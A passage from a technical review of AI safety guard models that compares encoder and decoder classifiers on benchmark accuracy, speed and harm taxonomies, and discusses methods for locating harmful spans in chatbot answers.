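Omni started from GLiNER2 and was then trained on safety data. This training did not improve GLiNER2's score on the Aegis responses, even though the data included the Aegis training set. It nearly doubled the score on the PolyGuard responses, but Omni still scored 20 points below YuFeng-XGuard. On prompts, the training raised the score on both benchmarks.

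Minko and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weakest on answers, especially long or multilingual ones. One reason may be that they trained the models on inputs of at most 384 tokens, too short to fit a typical harmful answer in FineHarm.

Their remedy is to have the joint encoder send uncertain cases to YuFeng-XGuard, which takes more compute to run. On PolyGuard, this raised F1 substantially, to 70.2%, but the encoder sent it 58% of the responses, and F1 was still 9 points lower than when YuFeng-XGuard checked all of them.

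GLiGuard's published results look much better. Over four sets of responses it averaged an F1 of 82.7%, against 84.1% for Qwen3Guard-8B, a decoder guard more than 20 times its size. The averages conceal large differences:

| Test set | GLiGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (answers to adversarial prompts) | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| SafeRLHF (answers with harm labels) | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| BeaverTails (answers with harm labels) | 81.1% | 86.6% |
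| XSTest (includes harmless questions that sound dangerous) | 74.3% | 92.1% |

These two columns probably don't use the same measure. Zaratiana and colleagues describe all their results as macro F1, the average of the F1 for unsafe texts and the F1 for safe ones. The checker in the earlier example of 1,000 answers had an F1 of 73% for the unsafe class, but its F1 for the safe class is 97%, so its macro F1 is 85%.

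The decoder guards' scores seem to be F1 on the unsafe class. For WildGuard, another decoder guard, the GLiGuard paper lists 86.3%, 64.2%, 84.4% and 94.7% on the four sets. *RealGuard* (2026) lists nearly the same scores (86.0%, 64.1%, 84.1% and 94.7%) and labels them only as F1. If GLiGuard's own scores are macro F1, the 1.4-point gap to Qwen3Guard is meaningless because it compares two different metrics.

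Stepanov and Smechov tested all the models with one program and one measure, macro F1. Over 12 datasets, the large version of Opir averaged 80.45%, almost level with the best decoder guard, Nemotron Safety Guard v3, at 80.61%. But only four of these datasets consist of model responses, and the others are mostly prompts. Averaging those four separately gives a somewhat different picture:

| Model | Type | All 12 datasets | Four response datasets |
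|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | decoder | 80.6% | 86.3% |
| Opir, large | encoder | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | decoder | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| WildGuard | decoder | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | decoder | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| GLiGuard | encoder | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | encoder | 67.1% | 70.7% |

On responses, Opir is 2 to 3 points behind the two best decoder guards, a small gap for a model of its size. Two of the four datasets come from the same sources as part of Opir's training data, so the gap may be wider on unfamiliar texts. GLiGuard and Omni are far behind.

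The two papers also report different scores for the same models. On SafeRLHF, GLiGuard scores 84.5% in its own paper and 74.8% in Stepanov and Smechov's, while WildGuard scores 64.2% in the GLiGuard paper and 92.0% in the other. The switch to macro F1 can't explain WildGuard's increase, because even a perfect score on the safe class would only raise its average to 82%. The examples or their labels must have been different. A provider choosing between these models would learn more from testing them on a few hundred of its own answers than from either table.

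Separate evidence suggests that a small encoder can be good enough for a verdict on a whole text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) presents LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters that matches much larger guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The paper considers two possible explanations, either that safety verdicts don't require such reasoning or that current benchmarks are too easy for it to help.

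### Speed

The case for encoders rests largely on speed. Zaratiana and colleagues timed the models on an Nvidia A100 graphics card with 80 GB of memory, checking one text at a time:

| Model | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 426 ms | 486 ms |

ShieldGemma is more than three times as large as Qwen3Guard but faster, because its verdict is a single token. Much of a decoder guard's running time therefore depends on the number of tokens it generates, and a shorter output format would remove some of the encoder's speed advantage.

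Speed also depends on the serving software. Zaratiana and colleagues ran the decoder guards with a standard research library. Stepanov and Smechov used vLLM, a program designed to run language models efficiently, and measured 91 ms for Qwen3Guard-8B at 1,024 tokens against 29 ms for GLiGuard. GLiGuard's advantage was therefore threefold on long texts in this test, compared with 16-fold on short texts in the first. They didn't record the hardware in their log, so only the ratios within it are informative. In the same log, Qwen3Guard processed 65 long texts per second and GLiGuard only 43, so the encoder may not be faster for a service that checks long answers in bulk.

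Minko and colleagues also used an 80 GB A100. GLiNER Guard's bi-encoder took 19 ms per request, YuFeng-XGuard 51 ms and WildGuard 744 ms. With optimised software and many simultaneous requests, the joint encoder handled 194 requests per second and finished 99% of them within 0.9 seconds.

The smallest version of Opir needed 9 ms for 1,024 tokens in Stepanov and Smechov's log, but it only distinguishes safe from unsafe.

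### One model for both jobs

Fastino's later model uses one set of weights for work that previously required GLiGuard and a separate detector of personal data. Its model card, *GLiNER2-Guardrails-PII-Multi*, documents two functions. The first, "extract_entities", returns spans for 42 types of personal data, from passport numbers to passwords. The second, "classify_text", returns labels without positions for six moderation tasks: safety and harm categories for both prompts and answers, attack strategies for prompts, and refusals for answers.

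Personal data appears on both sides of this division. "PII exposure" is one of the harm categories, so the model could return that label for the pharmacy's reply and separately extract 555-0142 as a phone number. The two results may disagree. If the model labeled the reply "PII exposure" but extracted nothing, the provider would know that something had leaked but not which text to mask.

The card's sample code for masking searches for the first occurrence of the extracted text instead of using the position that the model can return. If an answer gave the same phone number twice, the second copy would remain visible.

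Combining the tasks had little effect on average accuracy. In the release announcement, *GLiNER2-Guardrails-PII-Multi*, Zaratiana and Newhauser report an average F1 of 83.1% on harmful responses, against 82.7% for GLiGuard. On personal data, the average was 47.2%, against 47.1% for the separate detector. But recall of personal data fell by 7.5 points on legal texts and 5.6 on medical ones, while precision rose by 1.4 and 2.8. The combined model therefore misses more personal data in these texts, which is usually the worse error when the purpose is masking. Zaratiana and Newhauser suggest adjusting the threshold to recover recall.

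They also estimate that one combined model takes about half as long as running two models in succession. This time saving depends on requesting all the tasks in one pass, but the card's own example calls the model twice, first for moderation and then for masking.

The training data are divided in the same way as the outputs. Fastino trained the model on GLiGuard's whole-text labels and on synthetic documents in which the spans are all personal data. No person checked the synthetic labels, and according to the model card, the model tends to mark too many things as persons. As with GLiNER Guard, the two tasks share an encoder, but the training data include no harmful passages with a marked start and end.

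### Judging the answer by its question

A guard that scores well on whole answers may not have recognised the harmful passage, even internally. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model that scores an answer token by token while the chatbot is still writing it. An early version was tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because its scores depended mostly on the prompt.

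The same early version had a macro F1 of 72.8% on six ordinary benchmarks of response safety. This was well below the best guards, but high enough to hide how little the model relied on the answers. It could do well in training by learning which questions lead to harmful answers, because 98% of the unsafe answers in the training data were harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues then added 106,043 answers to correct this. Half were unsafe, and about half of those turned harmful only partway through. They averaged the weights of the original and retrained models, and macro F1 rose to 83.6%.

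They consider this shortcut specific to guards that score an answer while it is being generated. GLiGuard and Opir read the complete answer first, so they need to rely less on the question. But both can take the prompt and answer together, and neither paper reports a test with matched pairs. The models' response scores could therefore come from finding the harmful sentence or mainly from recognising a suspicious question.

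A provider could try to locate the harm with a whole-text guard by deleting one sentence at a time and checking how far the score falls. This might work for the pharmacy's reply, where deleting the last sentence should lower the score for "regulated advice". It would probably fail on a typical FineHarm answer, which has about ten harmful sentences, because the answer would still be unsafe after the provider deleted any one of them.

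## Marking harmful passages longer than a name

Harmful passages in chatbot answers are often too long for a model designed to find names. The mismatch is clear from the training limits of GLiNER Guard and the harmful answers in FineHarm, the dataset by Li and colleagues:

| Unit of text | Length |
|---|---|
| Longest span in training, GLiNER Guard Omni | 8 words |
| Longest span in training, compact versions | 12 words |
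| Average sentence in a harmful FineHarm answer | 20 words |
| Longest input in training, all versions | 384 tokens (about 300 words) |
| Average harmful FineHarm answer | 416 words |

The pharmacy assistant's sentence about the heart tablets has nine words, so it would fit in one span from the compact versions but not from Omni. An average FineHarm sentence would need two spans from a compact version or three from Omni. A typical answer has about ten harmful sentences, so marking them all would take about 20 spans from a compact version or 30 from Omni, and many would start or end in the middle of a clause.

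The whole answer is also too long for the model. Li and colleagues found that harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the answers, so cutting an answer off at 384 tokens would lose some of the harmful text. A provider could split the answer into pieces, but the model would judge each piece without its context.

Merging neighbouring spans is an obvious remedy, and Minko and colleagues already need it for addresses. Their Russian test set marks each address as one span, but the models tend to return the city, street and flat separately. Merging raised the F1 of the joint-encoder version of GLiNER Guard on addresses from 0.5% to 65.9%, but the same processing cut Omni's F1 on names from 83.1% to 52.3%. Merging would also be harder for harmful instructions, because a fragment of an instruction, unlike a city or street, has no label of its own that the model could have learned.

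Minko and colleagues tested spans only on personal data and ordinary named entities. A search of arXiv found no test of a GLiNER-type model on other harmful spans, although it did not cover model cards or company websites. Developers have at least four other ways to obtain such spans:

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tagging | The answer | A tag for every token | Broken spans, or stray single words |
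| Sentence labelling | The answer, split into sentences | A label for every sentence | Misjudges sentences that depend on their context |
| Quotation by a language model | The answer and written instructions | A copied passage, ideally with its position | Altered wording, or the wrong copy of a repeated phrase |
| Classifier gradients | The answer and a classifier's verdict | A weight for every token, then spans | Marks words that influenced the verdict but are harmless |

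### Tagging every token

A tagger usually labels each token B for the beginning of a span, I for the inside or O for the outside. In the pharmacy's reply, "idiot" and "Stop" should each get a B, and the eight words after "Stop" should each get an I. The B tag marks where a new span starts, so neighbouring spans aren't merged. A tagger needs no maximum span width, so a span can run for several sentences.

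*AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tagger of this kind for offensive language in English, Korean and Chinese. It is unrelated to the safety dataset Aegis 2.0. A language model uses the tagged spans to identify which words to soften when it rewrites a text. The five tags are O and two versions each of B and I, "soft" for milder language and "hard" for stronger language. An encoder computes a vector for each token, and a small network turns the vector into scores for the five tags. Two more networks classify the whole text and predict which social groups it targets.

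Choosing the best tag for each token separately can produce impossible sequences, such as an I straight after an O. Park and colleagues therefore add a conditional random field, a layer that also scores each pair of neighbouring tags and picks the best overall sequence. They then join the tagged tokens into spans and discard any span that is one token long or has no token with a confidence of at least 0.6.

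The rule against one-token spans, which Park and colleagues consider noisy, is questionable in English. If the encoder keeps "idiot" as a single token, the rule deletes the only insult in the pharmacy's reply. The rule makes more sense in Korean and Chinese, where each tag covers one character.

Training also has to deal with a severe imbalance, since more than 99% of the tokens are outside any span. A tagger could reach a low loss by never flagging anything. To prevent this, Park and colleagues make an error on an English token count 10 times as much if the token belongs to a soft span, and 20 times as much if it belongs to a hard one. With one of the two encoders they tried, XLM-R, the F1 scores were:

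| Language | All tags | Without the O tag |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9% | 78.4% |
| Korean | 97.2% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 95.4% | 72.3% |

The first column is of little use because, if the test texts have the same imbalance, a tagger that gave every token an O would get over 99% of the tags right. The second column is a better guide, and scores of 68% to 78% are respectable for a task on which people often disagree. However, these scores are for finding insults and slurs in online posts, which are easier to pick out than bad medical advice.

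A tagger also has a fixed set of tags. To cover GLiGuard's 14 harm categories, it would need 29 tags (a B and an I for each category, plus the O) and training examples for all of them. Because each token gets only one tag, the tagger couldn't mark an address inside a threat as both an address and part of a threat.

Park and colleagues trained their English tagger on HateXplain, which Mathew and colleagues published in 2021. It contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, named the targeted group and highlighted the words they based their label on. HateXplain was an early source of such highlights for hate speech, and researchers still use it, but it contains no chatbot output.

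### Single words and whole sentences

For a newer dataset, described in *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) combined HateXplain with four other collections and had students relabel 11,498 of the texts. The students recorded whether each text was toxic and which social group it was about. If a text was toxic, they also marked the toxic part, choosing either individual words or the entire sentence.

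The annotators marked the entire sentence in 33% of the toxic texts. So even when a text was short and openly toxic, they often could not point to anything smaller. The reported span lengths, which seem to leave out these whole-sentence spans, have a median of one word, a mean of 1.9 and a maximum of 11. GLiNER Guard's compact versions could return all of the short spans but probably few of the whole sentences.

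The students agreed only moderately on the spans, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model that reproduced one student's spans perfectly would therefore still disagree with the others fairly often. Moderate agreement is not unusual. Atil and colleagues cite 0.46 for the toxicity labels in HateXplain, while Park and colleagues give 0.61 for the dataset.

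Atil and colleagues fine-tuned SpanBERT, an encoder whose original training involved predicting missing spans, and compared it with language models that received only instructions:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, fine-tuned | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 45% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 22% | 33% |

SpanBERT's F1 is below both its precision and its recall, probably because of how the scores were averaged. GPT-4o marked too much and Llama far too little, which suggests they differed in how they interpreted the instructions as well as in skill. All three language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

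Most of the models scored much higher on whole-sentence spans than on shorter ones. This is encouraging for chatbot answers, where the sentence may be the natural unit. GPT-3, an older language model, wrote about 40% of the test texts, but these are short statements about social groups rather than answers to users' questions.

### How FineHarm got its labels

FineHarm is closer to the text a guard model has to check, but no person marked its harmful passages. Li and colleagues started with 14,064 harmful answers and 29,564 acceptable ones, mostly from the WildGuard dataset. An uncensored model wrote the remaining harmful answers, and three moderation services decided by majority vote whether each one was harmful. Li and colleagues first tried to label every word with the two automatic methods that they later rejected.

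In the first method, a safety-trained model and its uncensored version each assign a probability to every token in the harmful answer, given the tokens before it. A token counts as harmful if the two probabilities differ by a large amount (here, 0.5). The method depends on safety training making a model avoid the harmful words in particular, but a safety-trained model given half of a harmful answer may predict the rest much as an uncensored one would.

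The second method instructs GPT-4o-mini to make the answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and counts the deleted words as harmful. One example in the instructions deletes "fraud" and "theft" from "Financial gain, such as insurance fraud or property theft". Other examples delete words from harmless sentences. A polite refusal loses the word "request", and a sentence about treating others with respect loses "regardless of". The instructions may therefore have caused some of the method's errors.

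*You Only Prompt Once* (2023) describes a way to find toxic passages by deletion. A language model learns to repeat a toxic comment without its toxic parts. A program then compares the two versions and marks whatever is missing as the toxic span. Any harmless word the model drops by accident is marked too.

The procedure that Li and colleagues finally used has three steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
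2. The researchers keep a harmful answer only if it has at least one harmful sentence, and an acceptable answer only if it has none.
3. A program finds the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences and labels them harmful. All other words count as harmless.

This procedure marked 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words in the harmful answers to harmful prompts. The sentence labels are plausible for many answers. In one example, a user asks for sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean, steps for breaking into someone's email, and a breakfast recipe, and the chatbot supplies all four. With good sentence labels, a provider could remove the hacking steps and keep the rest of the answer.

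The word labels are much cruder. In the pharmacy's third sentence, the rule would mark "Stop", "taking", "heart", "tablets", "rash" and "clears" as harmful, but not "your", "until" or "the". Joining adjacent marked words would give three fragments, "Stop taking", "heart tablets" and "rash clears", none of which is a useful span. A model trained on these labels can learn that a sentence is harmful, but not which words make it harmful.

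The sentence labels may also be unreliable. The final dataset has 12,837 harmful answers and 16,245 acceptable ones, after losing 9% of the original harmful answers and 45% of the acceptable ones. If the second step accounts for the whole loss, the language model marked a harmful sentence in nearly half of the supposedly acceptable answers. The instructions may have contributed, because they tell the model to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences. They also supply the answer without the user's question. One harmful answer is a script for a video that incites hatred of a religious group, and it includes the line "United, we can overcome". Nobody could judge that line without the rest of the script, and some short answers are just as unclear without the question.

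Discarding those acceptable answers removed the contradictions, but it probably also removed the training examples a guard model needs most, which are safe answers about dangerous subjects, such as a warning about mixing cleaning products. The remaining acceptable answers contain no sentence that the labelling model flagged, so a model trained on them may raise more false alarms on real traffic than in testing.

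Answer length could also mislead a model. Acceptable answers to harmful prompts average 163 words, compared with 416 for harmful answers, so a model could do fairly well by treating long answers to suspicious questions as harmful.

Li and colleagues compared the three labelling methods by training the same small monitor, which checks an answer while the chatbot is writing it, on each set of labels:

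| Source of the word labels | Macro F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two models | 89.9% | 17.4% |
| Deletion by GPT-4o-mini | 92.8% | 5.6% |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences | 97.9% | 2.1% |

The third set was clearly the best for training this monitor. But the scores only measure whether the monitor judged whole answers correctly, not whether the words it marked match those a person marked, so they can't show that it found the right passage.

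FineHarm's sentence labels would be better than its word labels for training an extraction model. A developer could merge adjacent harmful sentences into one span. The model would need a much larger maximum span width, or a design without a width limit. It would also learn only one category, "harmful", because FineHarm doesn't record whether a sentence is a threat, a slur or a recipe for explosives.

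### Asking a language model to quote

A large language model can mark any kind of passage that someone can describe, without training examples. Getting the positions of those passages from it is difficult because it has to refer to the text by writing more text, whereas an encoder can label each input token directly.

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compared the main ways of doing this. The model can copy the whole text and put tags around the spans, it can give the character positions of each span, or it can quote each span and leave a program to search for the quotation. They tested four open models on names, grammatical errors, translation errors and an artificial task in which the same words occur several times. None of the tasks involved harmful text. For Llama 3.3 70B, the F1 scores, based on overlapping characters, were:

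| Output | Names | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the text with tags | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| Character positions | 27.7% | 36.6% |
| Character positions, with numbers added to the input | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Quotation | 81.7% | 48.5% |
| Quotation and its occurrence number | 81.6% | 86.5% |

Language models are poor at counting characters, so the positions they give often cut words in half or fall outside the text. Having the model quote the passage works well unless the same phrase occurs more than once. The model then needs to add a number, such as 2 for the second occurrence, so that the program can identify the right copy.

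Models also tend to tidy up what they copy. In one test, the input had spaces around a hyphen, "Saint - Gaudens", but Llama wrote "Saint-Gaudens", so a simple search of the input could not find it. Semin and colleagues prevent this by restricting which tokens the model can choose while it writes a quotation. The first token must occur somewhere in the input, and each later token must continue the passage from there. Every quotation is then an exact copy, though not necessarily of the right passage. The method helped in some settings, but Llama scored slightly lower on names with it, at 79.8%.

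Quoting long passages makes the model's output long. In an average harmful FineHarm answer, the harmful sentences add up to about 190 words, and the model would have to write all of them out again. Copying the whole answer with tags would take more than 416 words. Numbering the sentences beforehand and asking only for the numbers would shorten the output and avoid copying errors. Semin and colleagues' results with numbered input suggest that this could work, although they numbered words, not sentences.

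*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making language models less toxic by strengthening or weakening individual neurons, uses quotation to identify which words in a toxic text to suppress. After a classifier judged a text toxic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had to return one exact, unbroken passage from it, such as "complete idiot", with start and end positions. A program then checked that the text between those positions matched the quotation.

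This check catches altered wording and wrong positions, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the toxic passage. The instructions make some bad spans likely. If a phrase occurs more than once, the model must give the position of the first occurrence. If it finds no toxic expression, it must still choose some meaningful fragment and mark it as "contextual", and it may not overrule the classifier. These errors are acceptable for Wu and colleagues, who average across 500 texts. A provider that used the same instructions to mask text would sometimes delete a harmless phrase because the classifier was wrong. The limit of one passage per text is also too strict for an answer with ten harmful sentences.

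To make models safer, Wu and colleagues collected refusals and marked phrases such as "not ethical", rather than harmful instructions. They could find these phrases by searching for a fixed list of expressions.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with skilled human annotators at marking passages of text on three tasks, including finding propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with the human annotators, but they made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers and cost far less. Marking propaganda is probably closer to marking harmful answers than marking names is, since propaganda often takes up a whole phrase or sentence. The findings support using language models to produce training data, preferably with a human check on a sample. A large model is less attractive for checking every answer.

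### Reading the evidence from a classifier

Some language models refuse to handle harmful text. Llama 2's safety training prevented it from completing a toxicity test in *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, also called ToxiTrace, first uses an encoder to classify a whole text as toxic or not, then traces that classification back to the words that led to it.

The tool for this is the gradient, which measures how much the verdict would change if a token's vector changed slightly. The weight of token i, called its saliency, is:

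sᵢ = ‖ eᵢ ⊙ ∂ log P(y | X) / ∂eᵢ ‖

Here eᵢ is the token's vector before the encoder processes it, and P(y | X) is the probability that the classifier gives its verdict y on the text X. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and the bars denote the length of the result. In the pharmacy's reply, a toxicity classifier should give "idiot" a large weight and "number" a small one.

ToxiTrace converts token weights into spans by scanning them in both directions for sharp rises and falls and treating the stretch between them as a span. A more common approach is to keep the tokens with the highest weights, for instance the top 15%, but this yields scattered fragments. It works especially poorly for Chinese, the language that Li, Shou and colleagues studied, because encoders process Chinese one character at a time and a single character often means little.

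An ordinary classifier's gradients are often too diffuse for this to work well, so Li, Shou and colleagues also changed the training. They first trained the classifier on labels for whole texts and extracted rough spans from its gradients. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, then corrected the rough spans. In further training, a new loss rewarded the classifier for having larger gradients on toxic tokens than on others. One part of it is:

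max(0, gⱼ − gᵢ + 1)

Here gᵢ is the size of the gradient at a toxic token and gⱼ the size at a non-toxic one. If they are 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero only when gᵢ exceeds gⱼ by at least 1. Training also contrasts each text with two explanations written by a language model, one for labelling the text toxic and one for labelling it normal.

The test set contained 2,533 toxic Chinese texts with marked spans:

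| Method | F1 on characters | Time for all texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, top 15% of tokens | 43.0% | 2 minutes |
| Ordinary classifier, two-way scan | 55.2% | 2 minutes |
| ToxiTrace | 77.6% | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model | 74.7% | 15 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | about 90 minutes |

ToxiTrace comes close to Gemini in a small fraction of the running time. But it learned to find spans partly from training spans that Gemini had corrected, not from whole-text labels alone. When Li, Shou and colleagues left out these corrections, F1 fell from 77.9% to 72.0% on a looser measure that accepts a span if more than half of it overlaps. Without the gradient loss, F1 fell to 65.2%, about the same as for the ordinary classifier. So the corrections account for roughly half of the improvement, mainly by raising recall.

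They also tested whether the spans influenced the classifier by masking them and classifying the text again. The predicted probability of toxicity dropped more for ToxiTrace than for the ordinary classifier. Masking the same number of random tokens slightly raised the probability, from 0.887 to 0.902. This is good evidence that the spans explain the classification, but it doesn't show that the classification is correct. If a classifier wrongly treats the name of an ethnic group as toxic, its gradients will highlight that name.

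A developer could in principle apply the same technique to an open whole-text guard such as GLiGuard, computing the gradients of its score for "regulated advice" to find the sentence about the heart tablets. This would take extra computation only for flagged answers. The results might be worse than for Chinese posts, because the scan relies on sharp changes in weight, and in an answer with many harmful sentences the weights may be too spread out to show any.

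## The safety categories that flagging must cover

Before anyone can mark a harmful passage, someone has to decide what counts as harmful. Developers usually write that decision down as a taxonomy, an ordered list of safety categories with their definitions. In 2024, MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, spent ten weeks on a new taxonomy and compared it with 17 others. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) reports that the categories were similar. The working group still wanted its own list because the existing ones had gaps and didn't fit the scope of its benchmark. Other developers have probably reasoned the same way, which would explain why there are so many similar taxonomies.

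### Eight lists

The current MLCommons list has 12 hazards and belongs to a benchmark that grades chatbots on their answers to 1,000 prompts per hazard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines each hazard by what acceptable and unacceptable answers may contain. The list omits bias because MLCommons tests single answers and considers bias a hazard that shows only over longer or repeated conversations.

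Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset for training guard models, has 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. When a text fitted none of the core categories, annotators could choose "Other" and name or describe the hazard themselves (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, *Aegis2.0*, 2025). The researchers later standardised these answers into the nine finer categories, which include malware, fraud and unauthorised advice.

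NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), the model card of a decoder guard, lists these 21 categories plus "Other" and "Needs Caution", for a total of 23. A smaller NVIDIA guard has 22, according to *Nemotron Content Safety*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset of questions and answers for training safer chatbots and lists 19 harm categories. The other four lists come from OpenAI's moderation service and three guard models, GLiGuard, GLiNER Guard and Opir.

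| Taxonomy | Categories | Of which name a harm or topic | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | 19 | Labels for training data | June 2024 |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | 13 | Output of a moderation service | September 2024 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core, 9 finer | 21 | Labels for training data | January 2025 |
| MLCommons AILuminate | 12 | 12 | Grading chatbots | March 2025 |
| NVIDIA's decoder guard | 23 | 21 | Output of a guard model | August 2025 |
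| GLiGuard | 14 | 13 | Output of a guard model | May 2026 |
| GLiNER Guard | 30 | 29 | Output of a guard model | May 2026 |
| Opir | 996 | 952 | Training data and output of a guard model | May 2026 |

The third column leaves out labels such as "Other", "none" and "Needs Caution". It still overstates the coverage of the longer lists, because several of GLiNER Guard's 29 labels are only topics, such as "lgbt", which Minko and colleagues place in a list called "Harmful Content".

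Opir's 996 labels consist of 16 top-level categories, 126 middle categories and 854 leaf labels at the bottom. A personal insult is therefore counted three times, as "personal_insults" and as part of the broader "harassment_and_abuse" and "toxicity". Of the 996 labels, 44 belong to branches for benign and uncertain texts. In the table that Stepanov and Smechov give for the 16 branches, nine have exactly six times as many leaf labels as middle categories. Real harms are unlikely to divide so regularly, so the size of the list probably depends more on how it was written than on the number of distinct harms. The level of detail also varies between branches, with 177 leaf labels for biological, medical and environmental harm but only 30 each for self-harm and child safety.

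There is some evidence that a longer list of categories helps, at least up to a point. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues found that their guard model told safe texts from unsafe ones more accurately when its instructions included the nine finer categories as well as the core ones. They attribute this to the test data, which contained phishing, malware and other harms that the core categories don't cover. But each added category also creates another chance of a false alarm.

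Short category lists help with training. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that groups the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. A developer can convert the seven back into the original hazards to compare results, but this loses information because the label for a combined category doesn't show which hazard was present.

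### The shared core

Eight subjects appear in some form in the MLCommons, Aegis 2.0, GLiGuard, GLiNER Guard and Opir lists. OpenAI's moderation categories cover all of them except privacy.

Many of the published definitions are awkward for checking outputs because they also describe what users write. Aegis 2.0 has a category for "Criminal Planning/Confessions", and a chatbot has little to confess. GLiGuard's category for personal data covers requests for it as well as disclosures. The definitions below mostly follow MLCommons, whose standard applies to answers only:

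| Category | A violating output would have to | An acceptable output might |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | enable, encourage or endorse unlawful violence against people or animals | describe a murder in a history lesson |
| Self-harm | enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | give information about suicide |
| Sexual content | contain pornography or engage the user in erotic chat | describe a sex act in clinical terms |
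| Child safety | describe, enable, encourage or endorse the sexual abuse of someone under 18 | explain the warning signs of abuse |
| Hate and harassment | demean people for a characteristic such as race or religion, or abuse a particular person | discuss hateful views from the past |
| Crime | enable, encourage or endorse crimes such as fraud, theft, drug making or hacking | explain how a well-known fraud worked |
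| Weapons | enable or encourage the illegal making of weapons, from firearms to nerve gas | describe the use of nerve gas in a war |
| Privacy | reveal non-public information that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security | repeat publicly available facts about a person |

Most of the core categories allow a chatbot to describe a harm but not to help with it. Child safety is stricter, since even describing abuse is a violation. The difference between describing and helping can depend on the level of detail. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues allow general information that anyone could find with a search engine, unless the user shows malicious intent. They don't allow obscure knowledge that would enable a crime, or a plan of action put together from public facts. Characters in a story may also say things that the chatbot may not. In a scene about a bank robbery, one robber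 can urge the other to go through with it, although the chatbot must not urge a user to rob a bank. A checker given only the robber's line can't apply this rule.

Harassment is the least settled of the core categories. The MLCommons standard allows an answer to demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record. "He is an idiot", from the pharmacy assistant's reply, would presumably pass because it doesn't attack a protected characteristic. GLiGuard has a similarly limited hate category and no separate category for insults. The same sentence would count as harassment on OpenAI's list, and Opir's list has a leaf label specifically for this kind of insult.

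The lists also disagree about how to treat people's accounts of harm they have suffered or done to themselves. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected texts that OpenAI's moderation benchmark labels unsafe but GLiGuard classified as safe. All of them were first-person accounts of accidents, sports injuries or past self-harm. One described a fall from a bicycle. Zaratiana and colleagues argue that whether such texts are unsafe depends on policy, and that GLiGuard's classifications were defensible. The question matters less for model outputs, because they rarely include first-person accounts of injury.

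A model may be poor at recognising a category even when the category is on its list. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues found that child sexual abuse and suicide were poorly represented in the WildGuard dataset. GLiGuard has a category for each, but its examples came from WildGuard's training set. When Stepanov and Smechov tested three encoders on answers from the HarmBench benchmark, the large version of Opir assigned the right category 27% of the time, GLiGuard 20% and GLiNER Guard Omni 3%. Some of these errors may come from converting one list of categories into another, but such labels are too unreliable for a provider to use for sending answers to the right team.

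The usage policies of large providers largely match the core categories. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 and Anthropic's of September 2025 both prohibit harassment, the promotion of self-harm, the sexual exploitation of children, violence, weapons development, illegal activities and violations of privacy. The policies of large providers differ on sexual content. Anthropic bans sexually explicit material in general, and Google's policy of December 2024 bans it when the purpose is pornography or sexual gratification. OpenAI's policies prohibit sexual violence and intimate content without consent, but have no general ban on erotica for adults. The MLCommons standard allows for this disagreement by treating sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, which a provider can switch off if it isn't relevant to the service.

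### Where the lists differ

Outside the core, a provider's choice of list decides what its checker can report. OpenAI's moderation service has none of the four categories below. The other lists treat them as follows:

| Category | MLCommons | NVIDIA | GLiGuard | GLiNER Guard | Opir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Only defamation | Yes, with politics and conspiracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
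| Political manipulation | No | Partly, in the same category | Yes | Only "political", a topic | Partly, under information manipulation |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with privacy |
| Regulated advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

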